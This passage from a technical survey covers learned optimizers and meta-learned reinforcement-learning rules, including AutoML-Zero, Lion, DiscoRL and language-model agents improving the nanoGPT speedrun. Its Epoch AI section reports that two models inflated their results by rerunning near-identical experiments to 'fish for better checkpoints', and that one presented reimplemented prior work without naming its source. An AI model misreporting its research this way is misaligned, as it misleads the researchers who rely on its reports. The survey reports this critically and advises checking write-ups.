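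The largest test was BERT-Base, where the learned optimizer updated 85.1 million of the 109.5 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as the largest meta-training model had. After 100,000 steps, the learned optimizer and Adam both had a validation loss of 7.410. But the much smaller BERT-Tiny had reached losses of around 3.5 on the same kind of data. A loss of 7.41 is equivalent to guessing among about 1,650 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.5 to guessing among 33. Neither optimizer seems to have trained BERT-Base properly. Adam's constant learning rate of 0.001 may have been too high for a model of that size, and Adam with the same settings also trained the word vectors and output layer in the learned optimizer's run. The learned optimizer did not diverge on a model this large, but the tie is very weak evidence that it works well at that size.

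## Searching over formulas and programs

Celo2 uses a mostly hand-written update rule and trains only a small network in the outer loop. An outer loop can instead edit the rule itself, by trying different combinations of gradients, running averages, signs and square roots. This produces a few lines of readable code.

A formula takes much less compute to run than a network. Lion, the best-known optimizer from this line of work, needs a handful of operations per parameter, while small_fc_lopt needs 180 multiplications. People can also delete the parts of a formula that do nothing and retune its constants for a new task. But formulas are harder to search for. Replacing a square root with a sign function is a discrete change, so there is no gradient to estimate, and the outer loop must train a network with every candidate. Candidates are also hard to run side by side on a GPU because each performs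 different operations. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) gives this as one reason for leaving program search out of its experiments.

### Neural Optimizer Search

In *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network, called the controller, to write update formulas. The controller picks two inputs, such as the gradient g and its running average m, applies a function to each, and combines the results, for example by multiplying them. It can then use the combined result as an input to another round. The researchers usually limited the available choices to allow between a million and 100 billion possible formulas.

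They scored each formula by using it to train a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They tried seven learning rates briefly, then trained for five passes over the data with the best one. Accuracy on held-out images was the reward in a reinforcement learning algorithm that made the controller more likely to write formulas like those that scored well. One trial generally took less than ten minutes, and a search took less than a day on 100 CPUs. They then retested dozens of the best formulas by training a much larger image classifier, a Wide ResNet, for 300 passes.

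Many of the good formulas contained sign(g)·sign(m), which is 1 if the latest gradient agrees in direction with the average and −1 if it does not. One of them became PowerSign:

w ← w − α·e^(sign(g)·sign(m))·g

PowerSign multiplies the gradient step by about 2.7 when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and divides it by about 2.7 when their signs differ. AddSign, a related rule, doubles the step in the first case and skips it in the second.

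PowerSign transferred fairly well to some new tasks. A small ImageNet classifier trained with a version of it reached 73.9% accuracy, against 73.5% with RMSProp, a precursor of Adam. On English–German translation, PowerSign scored 25.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against Adam's 24.5. Adam did better on language modeling. When every optimizer used a cosine schedule, the new formulas only matched plain gradient descent on the Wide ResNet, even though the researchers had used that architecture to choose among formulas.

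The advantage did not carry over to vision transformers. Six years later, the team that found Lion tested both formulas on ImageNet after tuning their learning rate and weight decay. The formulas scored 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points below AdamW.

### AutoML-Zero

Bello and colleagues kept the network and backpropagation fixed and searched only for the update rule. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the whole learning algorithm. Each candidate program had one part that set up the memory, one that made predictions, and one that learned from each labeled example. The programs could use 65 mathematical operations of the kind taught by the end of high school, but the researchers deliberately left out derivatives.

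Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for linear regression, with the menu cut down to the necessary operations, only about one random program in ten million did as well as the textbook method. The researchers therefore used evolution. The search keeps a population of programs, all empty at the start, and repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a few programs at random and select the one with the best score.
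2. Copy it and make a random change, such as inserting an instruction, deleting one or altering a constant.
3. Train and test the changed copy on small tasks to get its score.
4. Add it to the population and remove the oldest program.

The number of tasks determined what evolved, as it had for Chalmers in 1990. Real and colleagues generated regression data from small "teacher" networks with random weights. With a single teacher, the evolved program contained that teacher's weights as constants. No fixed set of weights could work for 100 teachers, and the search produced a program that learned its weights by backpropagation. The experiment used a restricted set of operations, chosen to include the ones a two-layer network needs.

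With the full menu, the researchers evolved programs to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, using compressed images. Each experiment ran on 10,000 CPU cores for five days, or about 137 core-years. In 13 of 20 experiments, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on new pairs of classes. The best program reached 84.1% on full-size images. The two-layer network reached 82.2%, after tuning that used as much compute as the evolved program's search and tuning combined. The best program also beat the network on three other image datasets. The network was a very simple baseline, chosen because the programs could not express convolution or batch normalization.

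Transfer to full-size images also needed human help. An evolved program might compute its learning rate by multiplying two unrelated quantities whose product happened to work well on the small tasks. The researchers had to read the code to find such lines and replace them with constants they could tune.

### The search that found Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, went back to searching for the optimizer alone and started from AdamW instead of an empty program. A candidate could use 45 common functions and two stored variables per parameter, the same number as AdamW. They used the same evolutionary cycle, with a population of 1,000 and two programs compared each time. Good optimizers were still hard to find, and none of two million random programs was as good as AdamW. Evolution also beat a search that had four times the compute but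 changed only AdamW's constants.

Each training run took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an early Google accelerator. Each search used 100 of these chips for about 72 hours and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. About 90% were equivalent to programs the search had already scored, so it trained networks with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them. Chen and colleagues ran five searches, then another round that started from the best program so far. They put the total at about 3,000 TPU-days, or about 99 TPU-months. That is a fortieth of VeLO's chip time, and the chips were older than VeLO's.

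The project as a whole probably used more compute. The paper also includes a histogram based on 50 search runs. If those were full-size searches at 300 TPU-days each, they took 15,000 TPU-days, not counting any tests on larger tasks.

Those larger tests were essential because the search overfitted to its small tasks. Chen and colleagues tracked programs on a task about 500 times larger than the ones used for scoring. In one run, performance on the larger task began to fall after 15% of the search, while the score on small tasks kept rising. In another, this happened only after 90%, and the resulting programs were better. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on progressively larger tasks. Programs that beat the baseline on a task ten times larger than the search tasks moved on to one 100 times larger, and so on. The target models could be more than 10,000 times larger than the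 search tasks.

### Lion's update and what people removed

Lion stores one running average, m. Its update is:

u = sign(β₁·m + (1 − β₁)·g)

w ← w − α·(u + λ·w)

m ← β₂·m + (1 − β₂)·g

The defaults are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, and λ is the weight decay. Suppose m is 0.5 and the new gradient is −2. The mixture is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, so u is 1 and the weight falls by α, ignoring weight decay. With a gradient of −6, the mixture would be −0.15 and the weight would rise by α. Apart from weight decay, every parameter moves by exactly α at each step unless the mixture is zero, so an unfamiliar model cannot produce a huge update. Celo2's output normalization gives similar protection. The user still has to choose α, and the best value is usually several times smaller than for AdamW.

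This is much tidier than the program the search produced. Software first stripped out instructions that had no effect on the result, which made up about 70% of a typical program late in a search. Chen and colleagues then simplified the rest:

| In the evolved program | What people did |
|---|---|
| Clipping of each gradient, followed by an arcsine | Deleted both after seeing no loss of quality |
| A hyperbolic cosine, stored in m | Deleted it, because the next step overwrites m |
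| m / √(m²) | Rewrote it as sign(m) |
| Two linked averages with constants 0.899 and 1.109 | Replaced them with one average, β₂ = 0.99 |

The last change is only approximate, because the program's own constants multiply out to a decay of 0.997, which averages over roughly 330 steps, while 0.99 averages over about 100. People also chose this program over others that did well, partly because it was simple and used little memory. Its weight decay came from AdamW, the starting point of the search.

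Earlier researchers had used the sign of the gradient or of its average, but the search found a new form of this idea. Lion keeps a long memory of past gradients and gives the newest one extra weight just before taking the sign. When Chen and colleagues used a single decay rate for both the memory and the weighting, a small vision transformer reached 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 78.9% for AdamW and 79.5% for Lion. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), which evolved weighted combinations of standard operations, also arrived at sign-based updates and beat Adam on vision benchmarks.

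### How Lion fared later

Chen and colleagues reported large gains from Lion on some tasks. On ImageNet, it raised the accuracy of a standard vision transformer from 75.5% to 77.4%. On a diffusion model, it reached AdamW's final image quality in 2.3 times fewer steps, and on two academic language datasets it gave speedups of 1.5 to 2 times. It also stores half as many numbers per parameter as Adam, and training steps ran 2% to 15% faster.

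The gains were smaller where overfitting was less of a problem. With strong data augmentation, the vision transformer's improvement shrank from 2.0 to 0.7 percentage points. For language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, Lion and Adafactor had the same perplexity (a measure of prediction error) throughout. Lion's models scored slightly better on language tasks, but Chen and colleagues considered perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They suggested that the sign operation adds noise that acts as regularization, which would explain why Lion helped most on smaller datasets.

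Later comparisons on language models agree with the large-scale result. *The AdEMAMix Optimizer* (2024) found that the best of many Lion runs did not beat a carefully tuned AdamW at 110 million parameters. The most thorough test, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), tuned every optimizer's settings one at a time, repeating until nothing improved. It tuned eight settings for AdamW, including batch size and warmup. Chen and colleagues had mainly tuned the learning rate and weight decay and, on language tasks, the two decay rates.

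Wen and colleagues measured speedup much as the VeLO team had, but in training data instead of steps. The table includes Muon and Soap, another optimizer that uses matrix operations, for comparison:

| Model size | Lion's speedup over AdamW | Muon and Soap |
|---|---|---|
| 130 million | About 1 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 300 to 520 million | About 1, with a growing disadvantage | About 1.3 |
| 1.2 billion | Not tested | About 1.1 |

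Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, but it did worse relative to AdamW as models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, even the Adam variant NAdamW did about as well as Muon and Soap. Tuning the baseline mattered more than most changes of optimizer. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double training speed for a model with 100 million parameters.

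*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) suggests that Lion could do better with a larger β₁ that follows a schedule, by analogy with AdEMAMix, the best optimizer in that comparison. These studies cover only language models, so they don't contradict Lion's results on images. AlgoPerf, where Lion placed 11th, did include image tasks, but Lion ran with one configuration for every workload. On balance, Lion trains language models about as well as AdamW with half the optimizer memory. That is useful for a formula found on tasks that took 20 minutes, but it is far from the twofold speedup in the original paper.

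### Language models that propose the edits

Most random mutations to a program don't improve it. A language model can instead read the current code and earlier results, then write a change that has some reason to work. The best-documented attempts to improve optimizers this way use the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss. In its optimizer track, entrants can change the optimizer, schedules, initialization and some other settings, and are scored on the number of training steps needed to reach that loss.

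In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Anthropic's Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) worked on this track for two weeks. They did about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, or 1.4 per run. Opus 4.7 cut the number of steps by 2%, from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930.

The company then ran a larger test, which it describes in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*. It covered 18 models and 153 runs, with eight H200s per run. Some of the best results, from Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, were:

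| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap to human record closed | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 days |

The percentages are based on a starting point of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Fable 5's best run took about 1,700 GPU-hours if it used all eight GPUs throughout. Fable 5 made half of its improvement on the first day, when it was only slightly ahead of Opus 5, so much of its lead came from running longer. Finding such a result takes more compute than the best run alone, because Prime Intellect ran each model several times.

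These improvements are real, but they are weak evidence of generalization. Evolution scored Lion on small tasks and the researchers then tested it on larger ones, whereas the agents worked directly on the task that determined their score. Fable 5's 1.21x speedup in steps came at about the model size where Wen and colleagues found that new optimizers looked best. The track also counts steps instead of time, so a slow update carries no penalty. According to Plushcap's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a summary of Prime Intellect's post, the leading models mostly found known techniques, not fundamentally new methods.

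### The Epoch AI test

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a method they had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a better way to train a language model after pretraining. It compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had SDPO in its training data or access to the internet.

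Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the starting baseline, or 35% before Epoch adjusted for slower training, and appears to have been adapted from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. The test covered a whole training method, not just an optimizer, and only one human discovery. But Fable 5 had more GPU time here than in its best speedrun, so a lack of compute does not explain the difference in results. The speedrun provides quick feedback on a single number and has a long public record of techniques that work.

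Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 described the repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." If the noise is normally distributed, the best of 20 identical runs will on average look 1.9 standard deviations better than a typical one. Any search that keeps the highest score, including evolution, has this problem, and the usual remedy is to re-test the winners with fresh runs. Because a language model also writes up its results, researchers have to check the write-up as well as the score.

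### Counting the proposer's training

The compute used in the Lion search, which started from AdamW, is fairly easy to state as a number of chips running for a number of days. For a language-model search, the GPU-hours above cover only the experiments, not the compute used to run the models that proposed the edits or the much larger amount used to train those models.

An H200 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the format normally used for training, so Prime Intellect's 14,000 GPU-hours come to at most 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is a sixth of what it took to train GPT-3 in 2020, and current frontier models take far more. Suppose the proposer took 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Counting all of that toward the optimizer search would add 2,000 times the compute used by the experiments. But the same model also writes code and answers questions for millions of people. If the search accounted for a millionth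 of the model's total use, its share of the training compute would be 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.2% of the experiments. That share is the right figure for a company deciding whether to run another search with an existing model. The full amount matters more to someone asking how much compute it takes to produce a good learning rule without an existing researcher, human or artificial.

The language model that proposes optimizers has also been trained on decades of papers and code about them, and FLOP counts leave out the work behind that research. Earlier searches had a smaller version of this problem. AutoML-Zero began with empty programs and needed 137 core-years per experiment to reach something slightly better than a two-layer network, while the Lion search began with AdamW and so inherited the human work behind it. In those searches, anyone can see what people supplied by reading the starting program.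 This isn't possible with a language model, so it is hard to tell whether a good proposal is new or recalled from the training data.

Epoch's test ran into this difficulty. By the time the group finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score in the test by partly reimplementing SDPO, which it presented without mentioning the source, but it did not match the original result. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. Familiarity with SDPO reduced how much these models had to search, but they still had to make the method work.

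## Learned update rules for reinforcement learning

A learned update rule for reinforcement learning replaces the loss. It determines what an agent should predict and sets the targets for its predictions and behavior, and an ordinary optimizer such as Adam then updates the agent's parameters. When VeLO and Celo2 trained reinforcement learning agents, PPO supplied the loss, and the learned optimizer only computed parameter updates from its gradients.

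In supervised learning, the data supplies the target, such as the correct label for an image. A reinforcement learning agent gets only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them, so the algorithm must construct its own targets. Most hand-designed algorithms have the agent learn a value function, which predicts the total future reward from each state, with later rewards discounted. Suppose an agent moves from state A to state B without a reward, values B at 10 and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Temporal-difference learning, the standard method, moves the value of A toward 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Using one prediction to build the target for another is called bootstrapping. If an action turns out better than the value function predicted, the difference, called the advantage, is positive, and the algorithm makes that action more likely.

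People invented all of these concepts. Researchers have tried to find out whether an outer loop can discover them, or something better, from experience.

### Learned Policy Gradient

Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave the outer loop almost the whole problem. In their Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs a policy, which is a probability for each action, and a vector y of 30 numbers with no assigned meaning. After every 20 steps, an LSTM reads the agent's experience in reverse order, so its output for each step can depend on what happened later. For each step, it produces a number π̂ and a target ŷ. The agent's weights w then change as follows:

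change in w ∝ π̂ · ∇log π(a|s) − α · ∇KL(y‖ŷ)

The first term raises the probability of the chosen action if π̂ is positive and lowers it if π̂ is negative. The second moves y toward its target by reducing the KL divergence between them. At first, y has no influence on behavior. It becomes useful only if the LSTM, which also takes y as an input, learns to set targets that help it choose π̂. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes y as a generalization of a value function.

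The LSTM receives the probability of the action the agent took, but not the action itself or the agent's observations, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments, mostly small grid worlds and chains of states in which the first action determines a reward at the end. They ran 960 agents in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, which took 24 hours on 16 TPU v2 cores (eight chips). The outer loop backpropagated through the agents' updates, a method that *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) notes is limited by memory. Oh and colleagues cut the backpropagation off after five updates, but an agent's lifetime was between about 780 and 23,000 updates, so the outer loop had the same short-horizon problem as truncated meta-training of optimizers.

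Meta-training nevertheless produced something close to a value function. When the researchers held the policy fixed and let LPG update only y, a small network could predict the true values from y almost as accurately as from a hand-designed value function. It could also recover values for shorter horizons, which the hand-designed function did not contain. A variant of LPG that received an ordinary value function and learned only the policy update did much worse on the training environments, so much of LPG's advantage came from learning what to predict.

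Agents trained with LPG exceeded human performance on 14 of 57 Atari games. LPG did worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, but beat it on a few games. The researchers had used two of the 57 games to choose the rule and its settings. The number of games with superhuman scores grew as they added toy environments, and the chains helped most.

### From a learned rule to a formula

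*Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) gave the outer loop much less to learn. PPO increases the probability of actions with positive advantages but limits the size of each change. Let r be an action's new probability divided by its old one, and A its advantage. PPO maximizes r·A minus a penalty called the drift. With the usual setting, the drift cancels any further gain once r rises above 1.2 when A is positive, or falls below 0.8 when A is negative.

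In Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), a small neural network computes the drift from r and A. Lu and colleagues constrained the drift to be never negative, and to be zero with zero slope at r = 1. An earlier theory guarantees that any algorithm with such a drift, in idealized form, improves at every update and converges to an optimal policy. They initialized the network near PPO's drift, so meta-training could have left it almost unchanged if PPO were already optimal. They meta-trained the network with evolution strategies to maximize the agent's final return, using a physics simulator fast enough to train hundreds of agents per minute.

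They meta-trained LPO on one task, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and it beat PPO on most of the simulator's other tasks. Because the learned function depends on only two quantities, the researchers could plot it and write a formula with the same main features. They called the result Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO):

drift = max(0, x − 2·tanh(x/2)), with x = (r − 1)·A, if A ≥ 0

drift = max(0, x − 0.6·tanh(x/0.6)), with x = A·ln r, if A < 0

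For an action with an advantage of 1, PPO gives no incentive to raise r above 1.2, while DPO keeps 98% of the original incentive at r = 1.3 and 42% at r = 3. For an advantage of −1, DPO pushes the action's probability down to about 56% of its old value and pushes it back up if it falls further. Lu and colleagues call this rollback and describe it as optimism about actions that did badly in the past. DPO beat PPO on most tasks and doesn't require running a network. As with Lion, people derived the final formula from the search's output.

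### DiscoRL

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025, *Nature*) returns to LPG's broader goal. Its method, DiscoRL, meta-trains on full-scale benchmarks instead of toy environments.

A large population of agents learns in parallel, each in its own environment. Besides a policy, every agent outputs a vector of predictions for its current state and another for each available action. The meaning of these vectors is not set in advance. LPG had only the state vector. The action vectors let the rule use predictions about what particular actions lead to. Agents also learn an ordinary action-value function, so the outer loop does not have to rediscover one.

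All the agents share one rule network, called the meta-network. It takes in a stretch of an agent's experience, including rewards, policies and predictions, and outputs a target for each of the agent's outputs. Suppose an agent assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three actions, and the rule network's target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent's loss measures how far its policy and predictions are from their targets, and gradient descent reduces that loss. A recurrent part of the rule network carries information from one update to the next, so the rule can change over an agent's lifetime. The rule network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn by a random rule.

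As in LPG, the outer loop backpropagates through a series of each agent's updates to find how changing the rule network would affect reward. It averages this meta-gradient over the population and uses the average to adjust the rule network. A conventional actor-critic method with its own value function estimates the effect on reward, and is used only during discovery. To fit this in memory, the engineers recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them and moved parameters off the accelerators when they were not needed.

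The team produced two rules, named after the number of environments used to discover them. The *Nature* paper's methods section gives the number of agents and the hardware; the TPU-months below follow from two cores per chip:

| | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | 57 Atari games | The same 57, plus 16 ProcGen games and 30 DMLab tasks |
| Agents | 128 | 206 |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU v3 cores for 64 hours | 2,048 TPU v3 cores for 60 hours |
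| TPU-months | 45 | 84 |

ProcGen games generate new levels automatically, and DMLab tasks take place in 3D worlds. Counting only the discovery run, Disco57 used about 1/90 of VeLO's chip time and Disco103 about 1/48.

The paper reports that the best rule emerged after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34 billion steps in total. That is 3.4 times as many steps as LPG took, but Disco57's discovery run used about 170 times as many chip-hours, on newer chips. Most of the extra compute therefore went into more demanding environments and larger agents rather than more steps.

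### What DiscoRL achieved

Researchers usually score Atari agents on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. If random play earns 100 points and a human earns 1,100, an agent with 5,100 points scores 5. Disco57's interquartile mean over the 57 games was 13.86, higher than that of any earlier algorithm, including MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans using a learned model of the game.

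However, the outer loop had used those same games to discover Disco57, so the score is analogous to a learned optimizer's results on its meta-training tasks. The result is still evidence of transfer across scale, because the agents in the final tests had many more parameters and trained on more data than those used for discovery.

Benchmarks that were not used in discovery are a better test of generality. On ProcGen, Disco57 beat the published results of MuZero and PPO. In NetHack, a complex dungeon game, it would have placed third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams, without the game-specific subtasks and rewards that the leading entries used. It was also competitive in Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. LPG had earlier transferred from toy environments to Atari, but it lost to a standard algorithm there.

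Disco103 did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on every other benchmark. ProcGen and DMLab were added to the discovery set for Disco103, so its gains there do not show better generalization. Crafter, NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban were new to both rules. Disco103 reached human-level performance in Crafter and came close to MuZero's performance in Sokoban.

This supports the idea that more varied tasks produce a more general rule, but besides more environments, Disco103 had 1.9 times the chip time, 61% more agents and a new kind of 3D task. Both runs used about two agents per environment, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of total experience. Oh and colleagues found that performance improved with the number, diversity and complexity of environments, and with the amount of experience.

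The learned predictions also differed from LPG's. They identified upcoming events, such as large rewards, and future changes in the uncertainty of the agent's policy. DiscoRL's agents already had a value function, which may have allowed the other predictions to capture something else.

### Which search method to use

LPG and DiscoRL used meta-gradients, while LPO used evolution strategies. Alexander Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of finding such rules in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* They started with "black-box" rules, meaning rules represented by neural networks. They also trained a second network to imitate the first (distillation), fitted a formula to its outputs (symbolic distillation), and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write new rules as code. Their ratings were:

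| Method | Environment samples | Meta-training time | Speed in use | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | High | Slow | Slow | Bad |
| Distillation, same size | No extra | Slow | Slow | Bad |
| Distillation, smaller | No extra | Medium | Medium | Bad |
| Symbolic distillation | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium |
| Language model | Low | Fast | Fast | Good |

Distillation needs no extra environment samples because the second network learns from artificial inputs, but it does require an original network that has already been meta-trained. The language model typically needs tens of candidates, compared with thousands for evolution over formulas.

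The researchers applied these methods to LPO, LPG and two learned optimizers for reinforcement learning. They meta-trained LPO and the optimizers either on Ant or on simplified Atari games, then tested them on other environments:

- **LPO.** The language model's drift functions did worst on the meta-training tasks but best on new ones. They were close to PPO's drift, which was the starting point.
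- **A simple optimizer with eight inputs.** The language model did best on both old and new tasks.
- **OPEN, an optimizer with 20 inputs.** These include how far training has progressed and how inactive a neuron has become. In the version without memory, the language model and symbolic distillation both failed badly. In the version with memory, the language model wrote a close relative of Adam that transferred better than the original.
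- **LPG.** The researchers had no hand-written equivalent to give the language model as a starting point. Distilling LPG improved its average transfer from grid worlds to the simplified Atari games, though with wide uncertainty.

Symbolic distillation rarely improved generalization, although Chen and colleagues had suggested in the Lion paper that formulas should generalize better than networks. Goldie and colleagues recommend using a language model when a rule has a few understandable inputs and a good starting point, and black-box learning when it has many inputs.

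The language model's successes were small changes to known ideas. In a published transcript of its search for a drift function, PPO's drift function scored 0.970. The model's first proposal failed with an error, its corrected version scored 0.975, and no later proposal beat that. The model's best rule for the simple optimizer on Ant was a milder form of PowerSign. It made steps 5% larger when the gradient and its running average agreed in sign and 5% smaller otherwise.

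Goldie and colleagues meta-trained each rule only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The language model's optimizers also used a learning rate tuned for each test environment, which gave them an advantage over optimizers that set their own step sizes. On the other hand, o3-mini dates from early 2025, so its failure with OPEN's inputs is weak evidence about current models.

### Searching over complete algorithms

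In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) used GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to rewrite or combine executable update rules, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones. To encourage new ideas, the researchers banned actor-critic designs, temporal-difference learning and bootstrapped value targets during the search.

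Each candidate update rule was scored by training agents in five environments with five random seeds each, for a total of 25 runs. A generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs, so a ten-generation search took about 1,200 GPU-hours. In two searches with each language model, GPT-5.2's best rules scored 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude's scored 0.37 to 0.47.

The two selected algorithms, both from GPT-5.2, learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. One of them, CG-FPD, trains the policy to imitate those plans. The table compares it with PPO and SAC, another standard algorithm, in the five environments that evolution had not used. Higher scores are better:

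| Environment | CG-FPD | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 247.5 | 95.0 | 87.8 |
| Reacher | −2.67 | −3.15 | −2.05 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pusher | −27.2 | −25.5 | −25.5 |
| Walker2d | 1,604 | 3,163 | 4,595 |

CG-FPD won clearly on Swimmer but scored only about a third as much as SAC on Walker2d. The evaluation environments were not completely new to the algorithms, because the researchers tuned the algorithms' constants on them after evolution. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides that performance often fell later in training.

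Adding a value function back to CG-FPD lowered its peak score in all three environments tested (from 241 to 195 on Lunar Lander) but made results more consistent between seeds. Good peak performance in these small environments therefore does not require a value function, though one may help with stability. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms recombine existing mechanisms rather than introduce fundamentally new kinds of update.

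### Disco103 with a learning teammate

DeepMind released Disco103's code and meta-parameters, so other researchers can test it in settings that were not used to discover it. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (November 2026), Luo and Li used it to train agents alongside teammates that were also learning. A learning teammate changes in response to the agent, unlike the 103 discovery environments, which all had fixed rules.

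The study compared Disco103 mainly with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams, usually over 12 matched sets of random seeds. To separate an agent's own skill from its partner's help, the study also paired the trained agent with an untrained version of its partner and with ten unfamiliar partners.

On three simple team tasks, agents trained with unmodified Disco103 earned less over the course of training than agents trained with MAPPO in all 24 comparisons. In a navigation task, the Disco103 team's return rose by 1.07 over 131,080 steps, but when the trained agent was paired with its partner's original version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training. The improvement came from the partner's learning and the pair's adjustment to each other.

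Longer training helped. After about 1.05 million steps, Disco103 had a slightly higher navigation return than MAPPO, though one significance test put the difference just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.053). MAPPO still completed the task far more often. The table also includes Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen:

| | Disco103 | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation return, own partner | 1.83 | 1.74 |
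| Navigation completed, own partner | 67.7% | 94.5% |
| Navigation completed, unfamiliar partners | 46.1% | 95.0% |
| Overcooked score, own partner | 2.8 | 18.5 |
| Overcooked score, unfamiliar partners | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| The same, before training | 13.3 | 12.8 |

In navigation, agents could earn a good return by staying near their goals even if they did not both reach them, which explains how Disco103 could lead on return but not on completion.

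Training with either Disco103 or MAPPO made agents worse teammates for unfamiliar partners in Overcooked, as shown in the last row, which is calculated from the changes Luo and Li report. Some of these partners could already cook competently, and an untrained agent interfered with them less. MAPPO's agents learned habits that suited their own partners but blocked others, and they spent 28% of the time in collisions or blocked movement, compared with 13% for Disco103's agents. Luo and Li emphasize that Disco103 scored 3.3 times as much as MAPPO with unfamiliar partners, but its agents had learned little about making soup even with their own partners, so their higher score may largely reflect how little their behavior had changed.

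The clearest effect appeared in a simulated flocking task, where one agent can shelter the other from the wind. Luo and Li varied the strength of this sheltering and compared a partner that learned from the episodes it shared with the agent with one that learned from a separate copy of the environment. When the partner learned from shared episodes, Disco103's average return over training stayed near 0.30 at every strength. With the other partner, it fell from −0.17 to −0.49 as sheltering grew stronger. MAPPO scored higher with both partners, averaging between 0.45 and 0.56.

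Luo and Li suggest that Disco103 has no direct way to account for how its updates will change a partner's learning, since it was not rewarded for doing so during discovery. They also argue that the changing partner made Disco103's learned predictions almost uninformative, citing an entropy of 8.485 nats for a distribution over 600 outcomes. The maximum entropy for 600 outcomes is ln 600, or 6.40 nats, so that figure cannot be correct as described.

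Luo and Li then meta-trained Disco103 further with a learning partner to see whether the rule would adapt. In both navigation and Overcooked, it made no clear difference whether the partner in this extra meta-training was the same kind as the one used afterward. A longer version produced 48 altered rules, which they have not yet tested at scale on new tasks.

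## Cost and generalization compared, and the analogy with evolution

Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours for Celo2 and 4,000 TPU-months for VeLO, but the chips ran at different speeds, and the two optimizers require different work from the user. A fair comparison needs a common unit of compute, a measure of how far each optimizer generalized beyond its meta-training, and a list of what users must still supply.

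### Search compute in one unit

As with VeLO, multiplying chip time by peak speed gives an upper limit on a search's arithmetic. Celo2's search took 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) on an L40S GPU, which peaks at 362 trillion FLOP per second, so it used at most 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The table gives the same limit for the other searches, using the manufacturers' stated peak speeds for 16-bit matrix arithmetic. VeLO's range covers the types of TPU its search may have used, and Celo's figure assumes an L40S.

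| Search | Chip-seconds × peak FLOP per second | Upper bound, FLOP | Farthest reach | What the user still sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO | 1.05 × 10¹⁰ × (1.2 to 2.8) × 10¹⁴ | 1.3 to 2.9 × 10²⁴ | Models of about 500 million parameters, 20 times larger than nearly all meta-training problems | Run length; sometimes weight decay or gradient clipping |
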